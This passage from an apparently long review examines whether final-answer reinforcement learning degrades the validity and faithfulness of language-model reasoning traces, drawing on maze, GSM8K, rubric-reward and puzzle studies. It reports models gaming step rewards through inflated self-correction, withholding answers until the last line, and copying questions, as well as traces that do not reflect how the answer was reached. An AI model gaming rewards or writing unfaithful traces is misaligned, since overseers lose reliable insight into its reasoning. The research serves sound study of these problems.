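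The first of these comparisons is uninformative because the researchers assessed coherence only for correct answers and counted everything else as incoherent. In a group defined by the base model's failure, the base model has to score 0%, however good its steps were. A trace with perfect logic and one error in the last subtraction would get the same score as nonsense.

The comparison on problems that both models solved is meaningful, but the size of the difference is uncertain. GPT-4o scored only 57.8% on a set of human-labelled responses that contained 25 responses for each kind of error and 100 without errors, so a judge that called every response error-free would have scored about 50%. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes don't matter for this comparison, such as confusing one kind of error with another or overlooking a missing box. But GPT-4o was also instructed not to flag an error when in doubt,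 which would tend to raise both models' coherence scores.

The results for 4 and 16 attempts have the same weakness as CoT-Pass@K. A problem counts as coherent if at least one correct response has no errors, so a model that is right more often has an advantage. The single-attempt result avoids this weakness and suggests that training made the small model's correct solutions more coherent, but Samineni and colleagues warn against reading it as a gain in validity.

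### Traces that a program can check

A program can replace the judge if the steps follow fixed rules. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid by imitating A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has discovered but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the most promising cell from the list, marks it as closed and adds its reachable neighbors. When it closes the goal, it returns the path.

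Each line of a trace records one such operation, with the cell's coordinates, the length of the path to it and an estimate of the distance left. The checking program replays the trace and rejects it if any line is malformed, enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't a neighbor or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The trace must also reach the goal and produce the same path as the model's final answer. Because one bad line invalidates the whole trace, this test is stricter than any that a judge model applies.

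The researchers trained one model on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. They then trained both further with GRPO. On the kind of maze that each model had learned from, 140 steps of GRPO had these effects:

| Model | Correct paths, before → after | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
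| Random walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |

The random-wall model's validity also fell on the four other kinds of maze in the test, from 85% or higher to between 46% and 52%. The loop-free model's validity rose a little on every kind of maze it could solve at all, with the largest gain, from 87.4% to 92.9%, on mazes with long corridors. Because of these gains, the claim in the paper's abstract that training brought no improvement in validity is slightly too strong.

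To check the theorem from the previous section, we averaged the paper's results for the random-wall model over all five kinds of maze. The last column in the table below is β, the chance that an invalid trace still leads to a correct answer.

| GRPO steps | Correct paths | Valid among correct | Valid among all responses | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 86% | 40% | 10% |
| 70 | 61% | 68% | 42% | 34% |
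| 140 | 68% | 48% | 33% | 53% |

Valid traces led to a correct path at least 97% of the time throughout, so the theorem's main premise held by a wide margin. The theorem predicts that valid traces become more common, but their share of all responses rose only from 40% to 42% before falling to 33%. Meanwhile, β rose fivefold, which Wen and colleagues had not expected.

The theorem covers only the training questions and a simplified update, which may be part of the explanation. But the same rise and fall occurred on new mazes of the kind used in training. A more likely reason is that a model can only learn a way of writing traces that produces a valid one some of the time. Careful imitation of A\* may often fail partway through a long maze, and the checker counts those failures as invalid traces. A looser search might break the rules but reach the goal more reliably. The errors fit this explanation.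 The share of traces whose first error was a malformed line fell from 31% to 22%, while the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The two models may have moved in opposite directions because the random-wall model started with many more correct paths that had invalid traces, so training had more of them to reinforce. In a maze without loops, only one route connects the start and the goal, so a search with errors is unlikely to find it. A maze with random walls can have many routes, and any legal one earned the reward, not just the shortest. Before GRPO, 19% of the random-wall model's correct paths on its own kind of maze had invalid traces, compared with 3% for the loop-free model.

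Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on traces that belonged to other mazes. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they solved mazes about as well as the normal models, and sometimes much better. GRPO raised the loop-free version's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5% on the kind of maze it was trained on, while validity stayed at 0%. This matches the theory, since there were no valid traces to reinforce. The normal model reached only 89.6%, so training on irrelevant traces can lead to higher accuracy than training on proper ones.

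The researchers trained three more models on loop-free mazes, each with a different mix of correct example traces and traces taken from other mazes. When a quarter of the traces came from other mazes, GRPO raised validity among correct paths from 85% to 92%. When half did, validity fell from 81% to 74%, and when three quarters did, it fell from 30% to 13%. Accuracy rose in all three cases. The effect of final-answer training on validity thus seems to depend heavily on the habits a model has already learned.

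These experiments show that final-answer training can make traces much less valid while making answers much more accurate, and lenient judging cannot explain this result. They show less about how often this happens in ordinary language models. The maze models were not pre-trained on human text, and Wen and colleagues cite such pre-training as their reason for expecting sound reasoning to succeed more often. The maze traces used an artificial notation, and a trace could break the rules of A\* while still recording a useful search. The GRPO results also appear to come from one run per starting model.

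### What grading only correct answers leaves out

The main results of all three studies concern traces that led to correct answers. This is a sensible way to count false positives, but it can mislead as a measure of how training changes a model's reasoning steps. Over the first 70 training steps of GRPO, the random-wall model's validity fell by 19 points among correct answers but rose by 2 points among all responses. Validity among correct answers fell because the model had started to solve many more mazes, often with invalid traces. Before training, most of those attempts would have failed and been left out of the calculation.

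With K = 1, CoT-Pass@K is accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers with valid traces. For the random-wall model on its own kind of maze, this product rose from 46% to 54% in the first 70 training steps, then fell to 39%. At step 70, the metric alone would have suggested improvement, although the share of correct answers with valid traces had already dropped from 81% to 65%.

Training also changes which questions the model solves. As the previous section noted, newly solved hard questions can keep average step validity over correct answers flat even if the steps improve on every question. Comparing only questions that both models solve avoids this problem but leaves out the newly solved ones, where flaws are most likely. Samineni and colleagues found that the trained model's coherence was up to 96% on problems that both models solved and about 85% on those that only the trained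 model solved.

These comparisons also provide little information about the steps in failed responses. Training may have changed those responses from confused reasoning to careful reasoning with a single error, or the reverse. This matters to users who read a trace to decide whether to trust an answer, because they don't yet know whether the answer is correct.

Grading the failures with a judge model would not easily fill this gap. When Taşaltı and colleagues changed the final answer but not the trace, DeepSeek V4-Flash's approval rate fell from 93% to 18%. Such a judge would mark down the steps of nearly every failed response because its answer was wrong, so a model that became more accurate would appear to reason better even if its steps had not changed.

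## Final-answer rewards compared with rewards on the steps

The comparisons so far don't show whether another training signal would have produced better steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on steps for a natural-language task.

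### School problems graded by people

The researchers used a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The final-answer version started with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate those that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. Unlike GRPO, this method ignores failed solutions instead of making them less likely, but in both methods the steps don't affect the reward.

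The competing version learned by supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's human-written solutions, so this comparison is between a reward and imitation rather than between two rewards. Other versions used a reward model, a second network that scores each step. One reward model learned to predict whether the solution would end in the right answer, and another learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

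Two raters looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions from each version, all with correct final answers. The main figure in the last column of the table is the average of the two raters' results. The lower end of the range includes only solutions that both raters faulted, and the upper end includes those that either rater faulted.

| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
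|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation, then final-answer reward | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Final-answer reward | answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Answer-trained reward model as reward | answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
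| Imitation, then answer-trained reward model as reward | answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then step-trained reward model as reward | step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The first two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on final answers made many more errors in the steps leading to its correct answers. The versions rank in the same order whether an error counts when one rater finds it or only when both do. However, with 200 solutions per version, the smaller gap (7.9% against 4.8%) could be due to chance.

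This doesn't show that the final-answer reward damaged the steps. Nobody graded the model's steps before training, so it may have started with just as many errors. The third row is a better test of damage, because that model learned from human solutions before the final-answer training began. Its rate of wrong steps rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which Uesato and colleagues say is not statistically significant.

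More surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. When this model supplied the reward, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Final-answer labels can therefore encourage sound steps if the reward model trained on them responds to the steps. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

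The evidence for the drop from 12.4% to 5.5% is also weaker than it looks, because the whole improvement comes from solutions on which the raters disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters found it, the figures are 2.1% and 2.6%. The raters' agreement on whether a solution was free of errors had a kappa of only 0.34, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some of the errors are debatable. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but writes in between that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". This sentence makes no sense even though the arithmetic is valid, so the measure seems to mix validity with legibility.

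### Six kinds of false positive

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on the same 9,000 mathematics problems using PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Only the reward differed, with one copy receiving a final-answer reward and the other a score for its whole solution.

To find out what the mark should penalize, they first studied the mistakes of the answer-trained copy. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of error types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics revised it while checking solutions by hand. They counted six kinds of false positive:

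| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for numerator plus denominator (29 either way) | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Solving a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writing the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
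| Unverified assumption | Assuming without proof that a function must be linear | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Rounding too early, when the answer needs only one decimal place | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much worse than others. Many teachers would forgive a missing check that x is not zero, but a reader could not follow the jump from −827 to 73.

One solution contains three of the six kinds. The problem asks for every pair of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, that satisfies

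A + B = f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1

where A is the result of starting from n and applying f a total of g(n) + 1 times, and B is the result of starting from n and applying g a total of f(n) times. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tests f(n) = n with g(n) = n, and at n = 1 the equation becomes 2 = 1. It then tests f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n and gets 4 = 2. Next it writes down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, and gets 2 = 2. Mang and colleagues class this as the miracle step.

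The model then overgeneralizes by declaring the pair a solution after checking only n = 1. To show that there is no other solution, it sets g(n) = 1, which reduces the equation to f(f(n)) + 1 = f(n+1), and substitutes f(n) = n. It miscalculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n and gets n² + 1 = n + 1, which is false for every n above 1. This equation would rule out the model's own answer if it were correct, but the model concludes that its answer is the only one.

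The unexplained guess in this example is a fairly minor fault, because a constant function is a natural third choice and trying simple functions is a reasonable way to search. The missing proof is a more serious fault.

Larger models also produce false positives. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which all of the small model's correct answers were false positives. On these problems, annotators judged 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 to be false positives. Both are OpenAI models from 2025. o4-mini's count may be higher partly because its solutions were very short.

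### Answering without the steps

Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps occur when the model can already produce the answer without deriving it. They had the model answer without any working and listed its 64 most probable answers using beam search, a method that keeps the most likely partial texts at each token. The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. It was on the list for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other false positives.

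They consider memorization during pre-training a likely contributor. Sixty-four random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. The model also couldn't solve the problems reliably even when it wrote out its working, so it is unlikely to have solved them internally. If the model does recall answers, a final-answer reward could train it to rely on recall instead of sound derivations.

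The evidence is only a correlation, as Mang and colleagues acknowledge, and some of it fits other explanations. For a problem with the answer 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which could as easily come from estimation as from memory. The comparison may also rest on few cases: if it used the 21 miracle steps in the table, a gap of 20 points is about four steps. The researchers don't give a separate figure for problems that the model solved soundly, where the answer might be on the list just as often. They also didn't compare the results with the base model's, so the probe can't show whether final-answer training made recall more common.

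### A rubric as the reward

The other copy's marks came from a grading model that Mang and colleagues built in three stages:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric, or marking scheme, for each problem. The rubric had to accept any valid method and list concrete actions, such as stating the theorem that justifies a conclusion. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's own answer was wrong.
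2. Gemini marked a varied set of solutions against these rubrics. When the researchers checked 1,320 of its marks by hand, they found 12 too high and 7 too low.
3. A model with four billion parameters learned to reproduce the marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − |its mark − Gemini's mark| / 10.

During the main training, this grading model read each solution alongside the rubric and marked it from 0 to 10. The researchers scaled the mark to between 0 and 1 and used it as the reward. The marks were informative but far from perfect. In a test on solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those marked 0 were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those marked 10.

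Mang and colleagues compared the two copies on Verified Pass@N, which is essentially CoT-Pass@K with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the answer-trained copy had a Verified Pass@1024 of 26.7% (roughly 8 problems), and the rubric-trained copy had 62.6% (roughly 19). Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher for the rubric-trained copy, at about 84% compared with 58%, so part of the gain came from finding more correct answers.

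The mix of flaws also changed. In an automatic count, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to more detailed solutions, which create more opportunities for small errors.

In one problem that illustrates the change, the task is to find where a point in the plane started, given its position after six rounds of three moves each. The answer-trained copy treated each move as a full round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was right only because the point returns to its starting position every two rounds. The rubric-trained copy used this repetition to derive the answer, then made an error in an unnecessary check at the end. Both solutions count as false positives, but the second contains a complete derivation.

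### What the rubric experiment leaves open

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, graded the solutions used to train the grading model, and judged the results, so the rubric-trained copy might have learned what Gemini accepts. The researchers checked for this by comparing Gemini's verdicts with human annotators'. The two agreed 88% of the time for both copies, so a strong bias toward the rubric-trained copy is unlikely.

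The count of flaws leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks, because the rubric reward cannot correct flaws that grading with the rubric doesn't catch. But the rubric reward pushes solutions toward full marks, and any flaws left in those solutions are not counted, which could exaggerate the fall in miracle steps.

The human labels suggest a smaller effect. The annotators judged four solutions per problem from each copy and found these numbers of false positives among the correct answers:

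| Reward | Correct answers | False positives | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 152 (38%) | 251 |
| Rubric | 457 | 153 (33%) | 304 |

The difference between 38% and 33% is within sampling error. Gemini's verdicts on the same solutions changed even less, from 46% unsound to 45%. The rubric-trained copy produced 53 more sound solutions, but mostly because it got more answers right. These figures are consistent with a real fall in miracle steps if milder flaws replaced them, since a slip in a final check counts as much as a miracle step.

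Mang and colleagues report no results for the base model, so their experiment doesn't show whether final-answer training made the steps better or worse than before. The two copies also received unequal help, because a rubric can show the model which intermediate results matter, and those hints came from Gemini, a much stronger model. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of Gemini's ability. That would have required Gemini to score directly without rubrics, which they considered too expensive.

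### Five rewards on a small model

Palandye and colleagues computed their step reward with a program, so they needed no stronger model. The program compared the calculations in each trace with those in GSM8K's published solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. They penalized traces more than one and a half times as long as the published solution. This reward could give a low score to a valid solution that used different calculations.

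They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO under five settings and examined the traces from three of them, plus the base model. The validity percentages given earlier correspond to the following counts out of 45 problems:

| Reward | Correct answers on 1,319 problems | Valid traces out of 45 | Steps matching the published solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.1% | 25 | 79% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 18 | 77% |
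| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 27 | 84% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 | 64% |

With 45 problems, a difference of about nine valid traces could easily be due to chance, so the fall from 25 to 18 is not evidence that final-answer training harmed the steps. The gap between 10 and 27 is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but each setting had only one training run, and another run might have given a different result.

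The abstract's claims about the validity and length of steps-only traces both conflict with the results. The abstract describes these traces as closer in length to the published solutions, but they differed by 6.49 steps on average, compared with 3.64 for final-answer training. The paper's CoT-Pass@1 column contains ordinary final-answer accuracy and does not measure validity.

The drop from 79% to 64% in the last column of the table is even harder to explain. That column measures nearly the same thing as the step reward, so steps-only training should have raised it. Perhaps training did raise it on most problems but not on these 45, two thirds of which needed at least four steps. Or the researchers may have calculated the column's figures and the step reward differently.

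It is also unclear whether the base model answered without a chain of thought, because the sample of its output that Palandye and colleagues print begins with a proposal to think step by step. If the base model wrote short answers with little working, it had fewer chances to make an invalid step, so its 25 valid traces aren't comparable with the others.

Rewarding steps still raised accuracy more than rewarding answers did. But the last calculation in a published solution normally gives the final answer, so the step reward may also have partly rewarded correct answers.

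### Separate rewards for separate steps

Both of these rewards reduce the steps to one number for the whole response. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a number is wrong for an individual step. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, with its extended thinking mode off, and had a judge model grade each step. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with correct answers, and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with incorrect answers.

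Their alternative gives each step its own reward. GPT-5 writes a rubric for each problem, and a judge model matches every item on it to a numbered step in the response. The algorithm then compares the step's rubric score with the scores of the same-numbered step in the other responses, and adds the result to the usual advantage:

token's advantage = final-answer advantage + standardized rubric score of its step

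This assumes that step 2 of one solution is comparable with step 2 of another, which may not be true if the solutions use different methods.

Training with separate scores for the steps raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for training with a rubric score for the whole response and 67.3% for the best final-answer method.

Their effect on the steps is less certain. Xie and colleagues graded one solution to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The share of correct steps was 61% before training, 81% with whole-response scores and 85% with separate scores. Among solutions with correct answers, 0 of 4, 2 of 12 and 0 of 14, respectively, contained a wrong step. These counts are very small. Xie and colleagues also did not grade a model that they had trained on final answers alone, and such training might have improved the steps just as much.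 They nevertheless take the base model's 61% as confirmation that final-answer supervision fails to prevent errors.

### Gaming the step reward

A model can also learn to satisfy a step reward without reasoning better. After training on whole-response rubric scores, Xie and colleagues' model used an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per response on AIME 2025, up from 0.9. They classed 48.1% of its responses as looping, meaning the model kept revisiting its work without settling on anything. In one response, it revised itself 34 times and reached the length limit before giving an answer. Xie and colleagues argue that the rubric score rewards visible effort, such as checking, so the model learned to show more of it. When they trained with separate step rewards, the looping rate was 26.5%.

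But 56.8% of the base model's responses already counted as looping. They contained few self-corrections, so they apparently counted because they repeated steps or paragraphs. The rubric reward therefore changed the form of the looping more than its frequency. Without figures for final-answer training, we also can't tell whether the rubric caused the extra self-correction or whether any reinforcement learning would have.

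Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a general reason to expect gaming. Researchers usually train a reward model once, on a fixed collection of solutions. As the language model learns, it starts to write solutions unlike any in that collection, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. If those scores are part of the reward, training will favor solutions that the reward model overrates.

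Ye and colleagues therefore use step scores only to select training examples. Their method generates more responses than it needs, ranks the correct ones by average step score and drops the lowest. It then applies the ordinary final-answer reward to the rest. They report that this improved both accuracy and the quality of the reasoning. However, the method is fairly weak at filtering out flawed reasoning. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would have removed about 50%.

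Some step rewards have no useful effect. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes many attempts to reward steps in linear algebra and logical inference, using models of three sizes. The researchers divided traces into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. They scored the steps with a judge model, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave the models a meaningful learning signal. The researchers also found that even a plausible reward worked for only one type of task, because a good step in linear algebra looks very different from a good step in a logical proof.

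### How much there is to correct

A reward on the steps can reduce false positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) only where they are common, and estimates of how common they are vary widely. In Xie and colleagues' sample, half of the correct answers had at least one wrong step. Ye and colleagues used Claude as the judge and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

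*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 for every model tested. It attributes this to the large number of possible answers to a math problem, which means that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, models often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons, as expected when a random guess is right half the time.

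The difficulty of the problems explains part of the disagreement. In Mang and colleagues' human labels for both copies combined, 14% of correct answers on MATH-500 were false positives, compared with 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC23 and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. OlympiadBench had the highest rate even though many of its answers are formulas or functions that would be very hard to guess, which casts doubt on the idea that a large range of possible answers gives enough protection.

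The judge's instructions matter too. Mang and colleagues and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* both used Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge on MATH-500. Mang and colleagues asked it to report any error, logical flaw or imprecise point, and it rejected 30% of the correct answers. The other team asked it to compare solutions with a reference solution, and it found almost nothing wrong. The two teams tested different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of a strict judge's rejections are for imprecision that a more lenient judge would accept.

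## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A judge can approve every line of a trace that the model didn't use to reach its answer. Mang and colleagues' probe suggested this, since it often found the right answer among guesses the model made without any working, but it did not test whether the trace affected the answer. Yu and colleagues tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle, before and after RLVR, and found that training had no consistent effect. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17.

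### How the two scores work

The causal importance score compares p_k, the probability of the model's eventual answer if the trace stops after k tokens, with p_T, the probability after all T tokens. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 bit if one is 0 and the other 1. A trace's score is the average over every possible cut:

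causal importance = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T

Suppose the full trace gives the answer a probability of 0.95. If the probability was already 0.90 at some cut, that cut scores 0.3843 − 0.3777, or about 0.007 bits. If it was only 0.10, the cut scores 0.9982 − 0.3777, or about 0.62 bits. (The paper doesn't name the base of its logarithm. Natural logarithms would make every score about 31% lower.)

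A score near zero doesn't prove that the model had its answer before it began to write. The score is an average, so it is lower when the answer's probability rises early in the trace. A trace that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95 at its midpoint scores about 0.31. If the same rise happens in the first sixth and the rest of the trace checks the result, the score is only 0.10, even though the opening lines were essential. A model that remains unsure also gets a low score, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 counts as just 0.03 bits.

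To measure sufficiency, the verifier (GPT-4o-mini) replies to the trace, minus its answer, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two replies are the same and 0 otherwise. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals, so the choice of verifier made little difference.

The test is permissive, as the pens problem showed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter requirement called coverage, under which the trace must contain all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. But Yu and colleagues' test can also be too strict. One of their puzzles asks what Lucas is to his child James, and the model's trace states that he is the father. Once "father" is deleted, the answer can't be recovered from the trace, even though the question hardly calls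 for more reasoning.

### Forty puzzle tasks

The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks whose answers a program can score. Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, had some success but room to improve. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

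After training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. These figures are consistent with sufficiency falling on 17 of 27 tasks with smaller gains and on none of the other 13.

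A geometry task and a matrix task show the contrast. In the geometry task, the model finds the point where a triangle's three altitudes meet. After training, it worked out slopes, equations of lines and their intersection in its traces, and both scores rose. In the matrix task, the model applies a list of operations, such as removing a column or mirroring the grid, to a small grid of numbers. Accuracy improved here too, but the traces shrank to a restatement of the instructions with no intermediate grids, and both scores fell.

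Yu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to do such tasks without using its trace, so they trained it again on the same tasks with a prompt to answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both scores below 0.15, the model without reasoning was on average 5.3 points more accurate after training. On the remaining tasks, the reasoning model was about 18 points more accurate.

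This control makes the low scores much more convincing because it doesn't rely on cutting traces short. Its result also fits the vestigial account. However, accuracy can also be equal because neither version learned the task. On eight of the tasks with the lowest scores, accuracy after ordinary RLVR averaged only about 30%, so the reasoning may have been useless partly because the model never found a method that worked.

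### Other models and competition mathematics

The same training gave worse results on a smaller model and somewhat better results on a larger one. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores for both sufficiency and causal importance on most tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, sufficiency generally improved, though causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. Llama 3.2-3B, from a different model family, also ended with low scores on many tasks. On one logic puzzle, its entire trace became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

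The paper contradicts itself on the geometry task. The main text reports improvement for the 3B model, but an appendix says one of that model's traces deteriorated from an explanation of altitudes into an instruction to "use the formula". That trace probably came from the 1.5B model.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The last two rose even though accuracy gained only 45 points, so the 50-point threshold in the puzzle results doesn't apply generally. The size of the gain seems to matter less than the fact that competition problems are hard to solve without writing anything down.

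A trace can score higher on these measures and still be invalid. Yu and colleagues print one MATH solution to illustrate the improvement. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. Before training, the trace described the two boundaries and stopped. Afterwards, it listed the region's corners as (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and computed the area of that triangle as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A reader can recover the answer from this calculation, and the model may well have needed it, but the trace is a false positive because it reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning.

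### Two remedies

One remedy is to train the model on good traces before RLVR. For eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions, as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the traces but not the final answers, then ran ordinary RLVR.

| Expert traces | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
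|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy rose from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces. On the matrix task, the model began writing out the grid after each operation.

Every row used the same RLVR reward, which depended only on the final answer. Both scores fell during RLVR without expert traces and rose with them. As in the maze experiments, the effect of final-answer training depended on how the model wrote its traces beforehand. Once the model could carry out an operation in writing, doing so presumably helped it reach the right answer, so the reward reinforced that behavior.

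The other remedy, which needs no expert, is to reward these qualities directly. Yu and colleagues added either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the final-answer reward, and the setting that worked best gave the added score and the final-answer reward equal weight. To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. Rewarding either quality generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. Three additional training runs with the causal importance reward confirmed the accuracy result, but the verifier was too resource-intensive for similar runs with the sufficiency reward.

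A model can earn a sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier then has the question in both conditions and will usually give the same reply. Yu and colleagues therefore scored the traces again after also removing any paraphrase of the question. Sufficiency still improved, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

They did not run a comparable check on the causal importance reward, which also has a loophole: a model can earn it by withholding its answer until the last line, whatever it writes before that. In one sample from a model trained this way, the task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model fills two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers, such as 992 and 210, then answers 557. Nobody could have predicted that answer from half the trace, so the trace would probably score well. The sufficiency reward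 didn't ensure sound reasoning either. In a sample for the same task, the model trained with that reward counts ten swaps under each of two arrangements, then gives the minimum as −1 because the two counts are equal.

These samples are failures on a task that was difficult for the model, and the final-answer reward still penalizes wrong answers. But they show that concrete numbers and explicit steps, which became more common under both rewards, are poor evidence that the reasoning is valid.

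### Larger models

Yu and colleagues tested small models, mostly on puzzles, so the results may not apply to the systems people use. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut short the traces of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall across academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

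The researchers predicted the model's final answer at each point in a trace in three ways. They forced the model to answer immediately, trained a small network (a probe) to read the answer from the model's internal activations, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU, the first two methods were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started much lower and improved gradually.

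The table shows the average difference between the rates at which the text-reading model's accuracy and the forced answers' accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means the model's answer became predictable at about the same pace as the text revealed it.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary, even in models that depend on their traces for hard ones. The results also depended on model size. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

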